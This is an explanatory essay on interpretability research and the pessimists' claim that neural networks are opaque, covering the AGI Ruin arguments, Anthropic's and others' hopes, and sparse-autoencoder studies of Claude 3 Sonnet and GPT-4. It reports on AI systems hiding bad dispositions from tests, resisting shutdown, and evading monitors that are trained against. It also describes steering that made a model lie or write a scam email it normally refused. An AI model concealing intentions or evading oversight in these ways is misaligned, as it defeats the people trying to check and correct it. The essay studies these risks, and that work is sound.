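# Interpretability research and the opacity premise in AI alignment pessimism

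## What pessimists mean when they call AI systems opaque

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and what those quantities stand for. It bears on an older dispute about whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Many people who expect catastrophe rely in part on the opacity premise, the claim that nobody can tell from a neural network's internals what it is computing or what it would do.

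The best-known statements of the opacity premise come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2022 he wrote *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds do) would probably kill everyone. Items 25 to 33 of the list, which is on MIRI's website, deal with interpretability. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that answers readers' questions at length.

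### Trained, not programmed

An ordinary program consists of instructions written by people, whereas a language model consists of a fairly short human-written program and a vast quantity of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, in *A Full Description of an LLM*, a page of their supplement.

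The weights start out random. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama has a vocabulary of 128,256 of them. At each point in the text, the program combines the tokens so far with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary being next. The program then compares this prediction with the actual next token and computes a score, or loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. In a procedure called gradient descent, the program calculates how the loss would change if each weight w alone moved slightly, then shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Meta ran this procedure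 over 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 38 septillion arithmetic operations (38 followed by 24 zeros).

No engineer considers what a particular weight is for. In *A Conceptual Guide to Transformers*, Levinstein picks out the entry in the 109th row and 31st column of one matrix in the fifth layer and asks how anyone would know whether to raise or lower it. Gradient descent adjusts it by the same generic rule it applies to every other weight. Later stages of training reward the model for good answers and strengthen whatever connections produced them. Interpretability researchers describe this process in much the same terms as the pessimists do. Speaking to Lawfare, Josh Batson of Anthropic compared it to growing something rather than engineering it.

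### What researchers can see, and what they can change

The weights stay fixed once training ends. When the model processes text, it produces a second set of numbers called activations, one for each unit inside the network. A thousand tokens give Llama about 16 million activations at the input to the first of its 126 layers. Within each layer, one step expands the 16,384 numbers for each token to 53,248 and then compresses them again. The hidden units in the middle of this step are called neurons, and the whole network has about 6.7 million of them.

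Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Wiblin that neural networks are not literally black boxes, because researchers can see every weight and activation, but that researchers don't know what the numbers mean. The opacity premise refers to this lack of understanding, and nobody disputes that researchers can see the numbers.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones, which works tolerably well because only a few concepts matter for any given input. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations (often spread over many neurons) that they take to stand for one concept each. When they already know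 which concept they want, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that tells apart the activations produced by inputs with and without the concept. A probe typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it passes a threshold.

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means changing activations while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a small example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. In late 2024, language models were known for insisting that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had gathered the sentences that most strongly activated each position in a small Llama model and trained another model to summarise each collection in English. When the small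 model got the 9.11 question wrong, some of the positions most active on the word "bigger" had summaries about the September 11 attacks, calendar dates or Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. This is much better evidence than the summaries alone, because removing the suspected cause also removed the error.

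Yudkowsky writes that he applauded hard, because he had never seen anyone find an influence inside a language model's numbers and remove it to fix a problem. He adds that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

### The descriptive claim and the time claim

The opacity premise conflates four claims that can be true or false separately. The descriptive claim is that nobody now knows what goes on inside these networks. The time claim is that nobody will understand them well enough before dangerous systems exist. The absence claim is that examining a network's internals cannot show that it lacks a bad disposition. The repair claim is that finding a bad disposition does not give anyone the means to remove it.

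The descriptive claim is item 25 of the 2022 list: "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". In item 33, Yudkowsky goes further and expects the concepts inside a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to be so alien that they would not translate into human thinking even if the numbers became legible. In item 32, he argues that human words capture only the surface of human thought, so he thinks it hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system only by having it imitate them.

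The book's supplement compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's builders could have fully explained what every number in it meant and predicted the effect of changing one. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that current understanding of language models is less than a thousandth of that, though they say they did not calculate the figure. Many people outside their camp agreed that language models are poorly understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, eventually conceded that it was.

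Still, "no idea" is too strong if taken literally, since the Transluce team had some idea. Critics of the descriptive claim have also complained that its defenders count people as understanding a network only if they could write its algorithms by hand, a standard that would make neuroscientists ignorant about brains and most mechanics ignorant about cars. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry. Yudkowsky's question in item 25 is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?", and researchers could learn a great deal about a network without being able to answer it.

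Items 25 to 33 set no dates, so the claim about time rests on other passages. Yudkowsky says at the start of the 2022 list that humanity is not on course to solve the problems in time. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, he said that the work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, would probably accomplish "far too little far too late", though it might lie on the path to something important. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, and they doubt that it can catch up while each generation of models brings a large jump in complexity.

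The two ends of the guess differ by a factor of a hundred, so it is a weak forecast. They estimated that in early 2025 the field had perhaps 0.1 percent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent as much money. They had once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field, and they still would. The time claim therefore depends on budgets and on the pace of AI development, and new results could overturn it more quickly than the other three claims.

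### Mistaken or playing dumb

An example from an online forum illustrates the absence claim. Suppose GPT-3 states that the capital of Switzerland is Geneva rather than Bern. Could anyone tell from the weights whether the model is mistaken or only pretending to be? A mathematical theory of why training works would not help, since it would apply equally in both cases.

If a probe detects Bern in the activations while the model answers Geneva, ignorance is unlikely to explain the error. The error still may not be deliberate, because a network can contain the right answer and give the wrong one for other reasons. The small Llama model could compare 9.9 and 9.11 correctly, and did so once researchers suppressed the activations linked to dates and Bible verses, but nothing suggests that it had been hiding the answer. To show concealment, researchers would have to find a representation of the right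 answer, a representation of a reason to withhold it, and evidence that this reason produced the output. If the probe finds nothing, the model may never have learned the fact, or it may hold the fact in a form the probe wasn't built to detect.

Part of the difficulty is defining lying in terms of a model's activations. One participant in the forum discussion tried to define it through surprise. A model that lies should not be surprised when the truth comes out, and surprise is normally measured as −log p, which is also the training loss. But researchers would first have to convince the model that the truth had come out, and then separate its surprise at the fact from its surprise at the wording. The participant thought the idea was probably a dead end. The person who proposed the Geneva case thought that particular question might be answerable.

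Pessimists fear that an AI could have a catastrophic disposition, meaning a tendency to act, in some circumstances, in a way that would cause a disaster. An AI can have such a disposition without ever showing it in its behaviour, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility in a footnote to *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that an AI that knows it is under test may stop showing a worrying behaviour while the tendency behind it remains. The circumstance that matters may also be impossible to reproduce in a test. Item 14 of the 2022 list concerns a system that really could defeat its makers and knows it, a situation that first arises when it is already too late to experiment.

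To detect a catastrophic disposition, researchers need to find only one circumstance in which the model would act disastrously, or one mechanism that would make it do so. To verify that the model has no such disposition, they have to cover every circumstance. Behavioural tests cannot do this by brute force, because Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^51 different inputs of just ten tokens. Looking inside the model is attractive because one finding might cover whole classes of input. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in an essay on his website, where he blames opacity for developers' inability to set firm limits on what a model may do.

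Verification does not require proof, though. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some bad disposition, and tests it with a method that catches such dispositions half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall to about 11 percent. After the same result from a method that catches 95 percent, it should fall to about 1 percent. A negative result from a sensitive method is therefore strong evidence that the disposition is absent. This falls short of certainty, but Yudkowsky says he does not demand provable alignment and would accept a powerful AGI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

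His objection must be that nobody knows the catch rate. In item 17 he writes that there is no general way to put particular inner properties into a system "or verify that they're there", and in items 12 and 13 that many problems will show up only at higher levels of capability. The rate at which auditors catch faults they planted in today's models might then be a poor guide to the rate for a later system that is better at concealment. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, the supplement's main treatment of the subject, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that even with extreme luck the alarms would go off in only "a fraction of the cases". They do not expect AI monitors to raise that fraction, because they think a weak AI will fail to follow a stronger one's thoughts and an AI strong enough to follow them is itself dangerous.

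The absence claim is therefore about present methods and their near successors. Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible in principle, so a demonstration on a small network would not contradict him, but one that scaled would.

### After the alarm

In item 26, Yudkowsky writes that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not let anyone build a high-strength system that isn't. In item 27, he considers the obvious remedy of training the model until the detector stops firing. This training can lower the detector's reading either by removing the thoughts the detector picks up or by changing them into a form it misses, and gradient descent rewards both. Researchers have since begun to test how often the second happens in practice.

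Yudkowsky and Soares use the submersible *Titan* as an example of an alarm without a theory. OceanGate, which built it, answered doubts about its carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the acoustic sensors and strain gauges that would give warning. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

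The comparison is apt in one respect and awkward in another. OceanGate did have a remedy that required no theory of carbon fibre, which was to stop diving. An AI developer whose instruments caught a model plotting could likewise decline to run it. Yudkowsky's answer is in item 26 too: if one company refuses, another destroys the world two years later. Here the repair claim leans on a claim about competition between companies, and somebody who thinks that governments could halt everyone after a clear enough warning has less reason to accept it. (Yudkowsky and Soares do want governments to halt everyone. They doubt that companies would heed the alarm, and expect "profoundly thoughtless engineers" to retrain the model until it goes quiet.)

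Interpretability can sometimes help developers fix a problem as well as find it. Transluce found what caused a model to answer one question wrongly and removed the cause. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no engineer can yet directly remove a model's tendency to make things up, which ought to be easier than removing deception. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they make a similar point about AI systems that propose solutions to the alignment problem, which is how to get very capable AI to pursue what its makers intend. If developers caught such a system working out which parts of its plan they were least likely to understand, they would learn not to trust it but would still not have a plan.

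### What would remain if the premise fell

The pessimists' reasons for expecting AI systems to have bad goals are separate from the opacity premise and appear elsewhere in the 2022 list. In item 16 Yudkowsky argues that training a system on a target does not make that target the system's own goal, just as natural selection for reproductive success produced people who use contraception. In items 21 and 22 he argues that the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong goals, so its abilities carry over to new situations further than its good intentions do. He adds in item 23 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being switched off. Item 10 is about the jump from safe training conditions to dangerous ones. Item 3, which he considers the source of most of the lethality, is that the first serious failure allows no second attempt.

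Opacity rules out the natural reply to all this, that engineers would look inside and notice. Several lab leaders have made that reply to Yudkowsky and Soares in person. They argued that an AI that means to deceive its operators must at some point think that deceiving them would be useful, and that they would catch the thought. If the opacity premise were completely false, this reply would succeed within its limits, and some of the list would weaken. Item 31, that a strategic system can fake its visible behaviour, would matter much less. So would items 28 to 30, on people's inability to foresee the consequences of a smarter system's actions, because people could read the consequences the system itself expected. Even item 3 would weaken, because looking inside before deployment is a kind of attempt that does no harm if it fails. The arguments about how goals form and about competitors would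 be unaffected.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a lay reader's summary of the book, lists opacity as one of six difficulties, along with untestability, irreversibility, the adversarial nature of a smart AI, fragility and competition between labs. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that so many unlucky properties would coincide. That doubt has force if the pessimists' argument needs all six. Yudkowsky mostly presents his reasons as separately sufficient, and if they are, removing one changes little. Neither reading is quite right, because being able to see what an AI is thinking would make it a much less frightening adversary and make tests of it much more informative.

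Yudkowsky and Soares think transparency would not save anyone, partly because of their own history in the field. They began working on alignment before gradient descent became the dominant way to build AI, when it seemed a decent bet that people would understand intelligence by the time they created it. Even then, they expected the problem to be hard. In the book's supplement, they argue that reading an AI's thoughts would bring people only a little closer to that understanding, because they could read a mind without understanding it in detail or knowing how to change it.

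## Why some researchers rest their hope on access to the inside

Researchers who are hopeful about interpretability usually start from the fact, which pessimists accept, that people can read, copy and change every number in a neural network. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire points out that biologists have made great progress with indirect and imperfect measurements, while researchers with enough computing power can measure any layer of a network and run as many experiments on it as they like. Goodfire admits that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

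The hopeful arguments differ over what this access is good for, and so over which part of the opacity premise they deny.

### A medical scan for models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei agreed that AI models are opaque. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, its makers have no precise idea why it chooses certain words over others. He wanted a test like an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, to diagnose a problem and, after treating it, to check whether the treatment worked.

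Amodei's essay says Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly that interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. This bet is his own forecast, and it sets a higher standard than the company's target. As of October 2026, the target is less than three months away, or nearly fifteen months away if "by 2027" includes the year itself.

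The target is imprecise. Nobody can measure what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing how many there are, so in practice developers would have to estimate it from deliberately planted faults. "Most" could also mean little more than half, and in the earlier example, a clean result from a method that catches only half of all bad dispositions did little to reassure the auditor. The missed faults would probably include a disproportionate share of those the model conceals, since these are harder to find. Anthropic could therefore meet its target and leave the absence claim intact for the dispositions that worry pessimists most.

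The target also requires much less than full understanding. Six months after the essay, Clark (2025), another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that signs of situational awareness in AI systems are a symptom of something complex inside them that "we can neither fully explain or predict".

Amodei is less optimistic about the time available than his bet suggests. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. By his own dates, he could win the bet and the pessimists could still be right that understanding came too late. He hoped to narrow the gap by drawing more people into the field, which Goodfire guessed had fewer than 150 full-time researchers. He also favoured export controls on chips,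 which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even two years added to 2027 gives only 2029, which is before the earliest date in his bet. But he did not regard the race as all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems.

Amodei doubted that companies would slow down for safety, even within democracies. He thought a slowdown was barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, most likely from interpretability. This matters for the repair claim because a scan that showed a model plotting might persuade governments to stop every company at once.

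The scan would only detect faults. Amodei leaves fixing them to ordinary training methods and wants developers to keep the scan separate from those methods, just as researchers hold back a test set that a model never trains on. He says developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability readings and should not consult the scan too often during one production run. Even if nobody trains on the results, frequent scanning makes a faulty model more likely to pass. Suppose the scan misses a certain fault one time in ten, and each time it detects the fault, the developer trains a new version and scans again. If every version has the fault and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

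### Control without understanding

In "AI is easy to control", published in 2023 on a website called AI Optimists, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent and stress that AIs are "white boxes". Byrnes (2023) quotes their main comparison in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parents shape a child from outside with role models, rewards and punishments, and the child sometimes does the opposite just to be rebellious. Pope and Belrose argue that if people could observe and modify everything in a human brain, they could calculate exactly which changes to the synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. They say developers can already do this to a neural network, and can also control everything that goes into it, reset its memory and run the same experiment again.

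Access to a model's internals greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Suppose a trainer could alter Llama's 405 billion weights but see only the resulting loss L. To learn the effect of one weight w, the trainer would have to nudge it by a small amount ε, run the model again and compute (L(w + ε) − L(w))/ε. A single step of gradient descent would take 405 billion extra runs. Because the trainer can see every intermediate number, they can use the chain rule to calculate all 405 billion slopes using roughly as much computation as a few runs.

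Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replied that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what is going on in them. He wrote that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that interpretability research is slow. He also expected people to learn from it how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it, because wasteful parts of a network's design would be easy to spot and improve. If he is right, success in interpretability could bring dangerous systems sooner and make the time claim more plausible.

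Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misunderstood. He wrote that the white-box point has almost nothing to do with interpretability and holds even for a trainer who doesn't know how the network works inside. His argument therefore doesn't dispute that networks are opaque. It denies that developers must understand a network to correct it, since they can compute how to change its behaviour without that understanding.

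Byrnes thinks both sides should stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and accept two facts. Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and adjust them by gradient descent, which nobody can do to a mouse's brain. Yet if the model answers "apple" to some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in low air pressure could explain the fault fairly quickly.

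The remaining disagreement is about how far the training examples determine what a network does on other inputs. Suppose two networks, f and g, give identical outputs on every training input but differ on some input that never came up. Their losses are equal, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either, however precisely the trainer can alter each weight. If g would turn on its operators once it really could defeat them, the trainer can't tell, even with complete access. Soares gives the example of people who train squirrels to reproduce. They would not see the squirrels invent birth control, but this would be no evidence about what much smarter squirrels would do. Pope rejects all such analogies with evolution because he thinks the outcomes they cite have causes specific to evolution. He and Belrose argue that human values are easy for a network to learn and connect to its decisions, so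 an AI would be aligned before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation. This claim about whether training tends to find f or g may be right, but access to the weights does not support it.

One of Pope and Belrose's arguments does connect gradient descent with hidden dispositions. They write that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent will remove the plan, because it can dismantle the circuitry behind it and rebuild it into something that improves performance. This would undercut the absence claim without anyone reading the network. The argument works best against a plan that contributes nothing to the model's score. If the plan involves playing along with the trainers, and so also improves the score, dismantling it would raise the loss. Byrnes objects that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. But he suspects this is because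 brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, in which case the example is weak evidence about language models.

His larger complaint is that the essay assumes developers will train future AI much as they now train language models. A system that kept learning as it worked, as brains do, would be slightly different after every experiment, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. The optimists answer that their argument requires only some form of gradient-based training, and that developers could include the continued learning in their tests.

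### Whether capable systems must be illegible

An essayist on an online forum argues that AI probably can't be built from more readable parts, as the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" suggests it should be, because such parts probably don't exist. Separate lineages of animals became intelligent by packing in more neurons, and engineers spent decades on specialised programs for translation and speech before simple neural networks overtook them. Networks built on matrix multiplication are also comparatively easy to study, since the neurons in a brain fire at irregular times and even the strength of a connection is hard to measure. The essayist attributes most of the difficulty to subject matter, because any system that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 does has to represent most of what people write about, whatever its parts are. People therefore have to make sense of the system after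 it is built, as Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's tables of observations.

The essayist also accepts the descriptive claim, conceding that researchers have not explained the vast majority of weights in large models. But the essayist denies that this ignorance must be permanent, or that giving up on neural networks would lead to a safer kind of AI. The essayist acknowledges that this is bad news for anyone who thinks interpretability is too slow.

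One commenter replied that the argument defeats itself. Interpretability succeeds when it turns a network into a more abstract description that people can follow. If such a description exists, a system that people designed in those terms from the start could exist too. The essayist answered that such a system could exist without people being able to find it. It seems possible to rewrite any network made of a common type of unit as an exactly equivalent decision tree, but for many tasks, searching for that tree directly would take far too long to be practical.

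Defenders of the reply said that interpretability aims to find the algorithm the network uses, not just any equivalent. Gradient descent found that algorithm blindly with a finite amount of computation, so deliberate designers might need less. They also noted that programmers wrote good chess evaluation functions by hand until neural networks replaced those functions. These arguments support the reply in principle, but one defender conceded that the legible route would be slower, and expected it to succeed mainly in a world that had given up neural networks. The reply does little to answer the time claim while companies are racing to build AI by the faster route.

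The essayist's weakest step is to blame the subject matter for nearly all the difficulty of interpreting networks. Superposition comes from a network's structure, because the network has fewer neurons than concepts, and a commenter who accepted most of the essay said that it makes models much harder to take apart. Another commenter proposed building AI with its model of the world separate from the part that chooses actions. The goals might then become readable even if the world model did not, and reading the goals matters more for finding out whether a system plans to kill people.

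### A list of every feature

Olah (2023) challenges the absence claim most directly in *Interpretability Dreams*. He wrote that, for the sake of safety, people want to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals in averages, such as the expected loss over inputs drawn from some distribution. A claim that a model never does something covers every input, so a single exception refutes it, even one too rare to move the average.

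Researchers can't check a model's behavior on every input, so Olah suggests enumerating its features, which are fewer. If the model's activations are always combinations of features, and researchers had the complete set, then whatever the model did on any input would be built from features in that set. Checking each feature would therefore cover inputs nobody had tried. Olah calls the complete set "a hook to enumerate over", but he describes the idea as vague and highly speculative, and says it depends on solving superposition and scaling the methods up to large models. Two years later, Amodei put the number of features found in one medium-sized model at over 30 million, and thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

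A complete list of features would also be hard to use. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a detective novel, so finding one doesn't show that the model is deceptive, and a dangerous disposition might be a combination of features that are each harmless. Auditors would have to check how features interact, and a billion features make about 5 × 10^17 pairs. Olah hoped that people could understand features in families, such as the same detector at different angles in an image network. He admitted that it was very unclear how to capture the idea of a "deliberate" failure, which may be the only kind that matters here.

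*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the assumption behind the list, which is roughly that everything a network represents breaks down into features. It argues that weaker versions of the hypothesis are probably true and the strong ones probably false. If part of a network's computation does not consist of features, auditors could check the whole list, find nothing wrong and still miss the part that mattered.

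Probes do not avoid the problem. Olah gives the example of an image network with a detector for dogs' heads. One layer earlier, the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe trained to find dogs will succeed there too, although that layer may have no dog detector. A probe for deception might likewise respond to ingredients of deception that also occur in honest answers. Olah therefore prefers to start with small parts whose workings researchers can verify. There may be so many parts that researchers have to hand much of the work to other AI systems, and he had doubts about that as well, since people would then have to trust the AI that did the auditing.

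## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Olah's proposal to check a model feature by feature requires a way to separate the concepts that superposition packs together. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so people or other language models have to work out afterwards what each feature seems to represent.

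### Building a dictionary

Suppose that one layer of a model produces a list of activations, x, for each token. The autoencoder has many more features than x has numbers. Its first half, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here f is a list with one strength per feature, W_enc is a table of weights with one row per feature, and b_dec and b_enc are constants, called biases, which the autoencoder learns along with the weights. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations:

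x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, meaning the pattern of activations it contributes when it is active. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights and biases to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with so many features could reconstruct x in many ways, most of them meaningless mixtures of all the features in the dictionary.

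A sparse autoencoder can recover three features from two neurons without loss as long as only one feature occurs at a time. For example, let the feature directions lie 120 degrees apart, at d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Set the biases to zero, and let each row of W_enc equal the direction of its feature. If only feature 1 is present, x = (1, 0), and multiplying x by the three rows gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0). The same calculation works for either of the other features.

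If features 2 and 3 occur together, their sum is x = (−1, 0). The encoder computes −1, 1/2 and 1/2, so f = (0, 1/2, 1/2) and the decoder returns (−1/2, 0). The autoencoder identifies the right features but at half their true strength, because their directions partly oppose each other and each lowers the reading for the other. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case, but a feature that occurs alone would then come back at twice its true strength.

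The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If feature 1 occurs alone at strength 1 and the autoencoder assigns it strength a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9 instead of 1. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and using an encoder that keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

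Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose concepts 2 and 3 often occur together, and the autoencoder has a spare fourth feature pointing along (−1, 0). If the encoder doubles its weights and sets every entry of b_enc to −1, the autoencoder can reconstruct each single concept and the pair exactly, using one active feature for each. The penalty for the pair is then λ, compared with 2λ for reporting both concepts at full strength. The dictionary would list the pair as a concept, and nothing in the loss would show that it was a combination.

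A trained autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of reverse-engineering a network into breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. To guess what a feature does, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. The guess can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high automated score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many in which the feature is inactive.

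Researchers test a label by checking whether the concept is present whenever the feature is active, and whether setting f_i unusually high or low (steering the model) changes the output to match the label.

### From a toy model to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. One neuron in the model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The features were much more specific. One responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Removing this feature made the model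 worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

Even this feature did not cover its whole concept. It did not respond to the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), which activated a different Arabic-script feature. Bricken and colleagues also say they chose their detailed examples for ease of analysis.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that the public used. They applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, meaning that their squared error was at most 35 percent of the error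 from always guessing the average activation. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

Many of the live features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in computer code responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced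 without the error.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They reduced the share of dead features to 7 percent by changing the autoencoder's initialization and adding a loss term that revives dead features.

They also measured how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction x̂. Its loss rose to about that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. The more usual measure compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting every activation in the layer to zero, and the same dictionary scored 98.2 percent on it. Gao and colleagues prefer their own measure because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach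 the same error, and that extra features helped those models less. This favours the time claim, since a method that gets harder to apply as models grow may never catch up with them.

### Features for deception and secrecy

The safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet attracted the most attention. Templeton and colleagues found features for security holes and hidden backdoors in code, racist and sexist abuse, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. Others responded to manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time and hiding one's strength. These features are some evidence against the strongest form of the descriptive claim, Yudkowsky's expectation that the concepts inside such a system would not translate into human thinking.

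Steering showed that some of these features could control what the model did. With the secrecy feature set to five times its highest natural value, the model wrote in its private working notes that it would lie to the user. With the scam-email feature set to ten times its highest natural value, it wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write. These values are far above any the model reaches by itself, so the results show that the features can cause such behavior, but not how often they do.

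One experiment came closer to catching a lie. The researchers told the model to forget a word, and it said it had, although its design makes forgetting impossible. A feature for internal conflict was active just before it answered. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect. But the researchers already knew the answer was false, and they found the feature by searching among those active at the time. An auditor looking for a lie that nobody suspected would not know which answer to examine.

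These features are not evidence of bad intentions, because a model needs to represent deception even to follow a detective novel. *Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. Templeton and colleagues also looked at which features were active when people asked the model about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?". The top features included one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and another for people who say they are fine without meaning it. They warn that a feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is explaining that it is harmless. They say they found features that might plausibly help with safety, but did not show that any of them did.

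### The missing boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all 32 London boroughs when asked, and many individual streets in them. But Templeton and colleagues could find features in the largest dictionary for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

To see which concepts were missing, the researchers took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked which ones had a feature of their own. Concepts that occurred often in the text almost always did, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which is roughly one token in 12 million for the largest dictionary. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

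Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the model. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had, which they considered untenable. Even if Olah's complete list existed in principle, compiling it with those methods would therefore have been too expensive.

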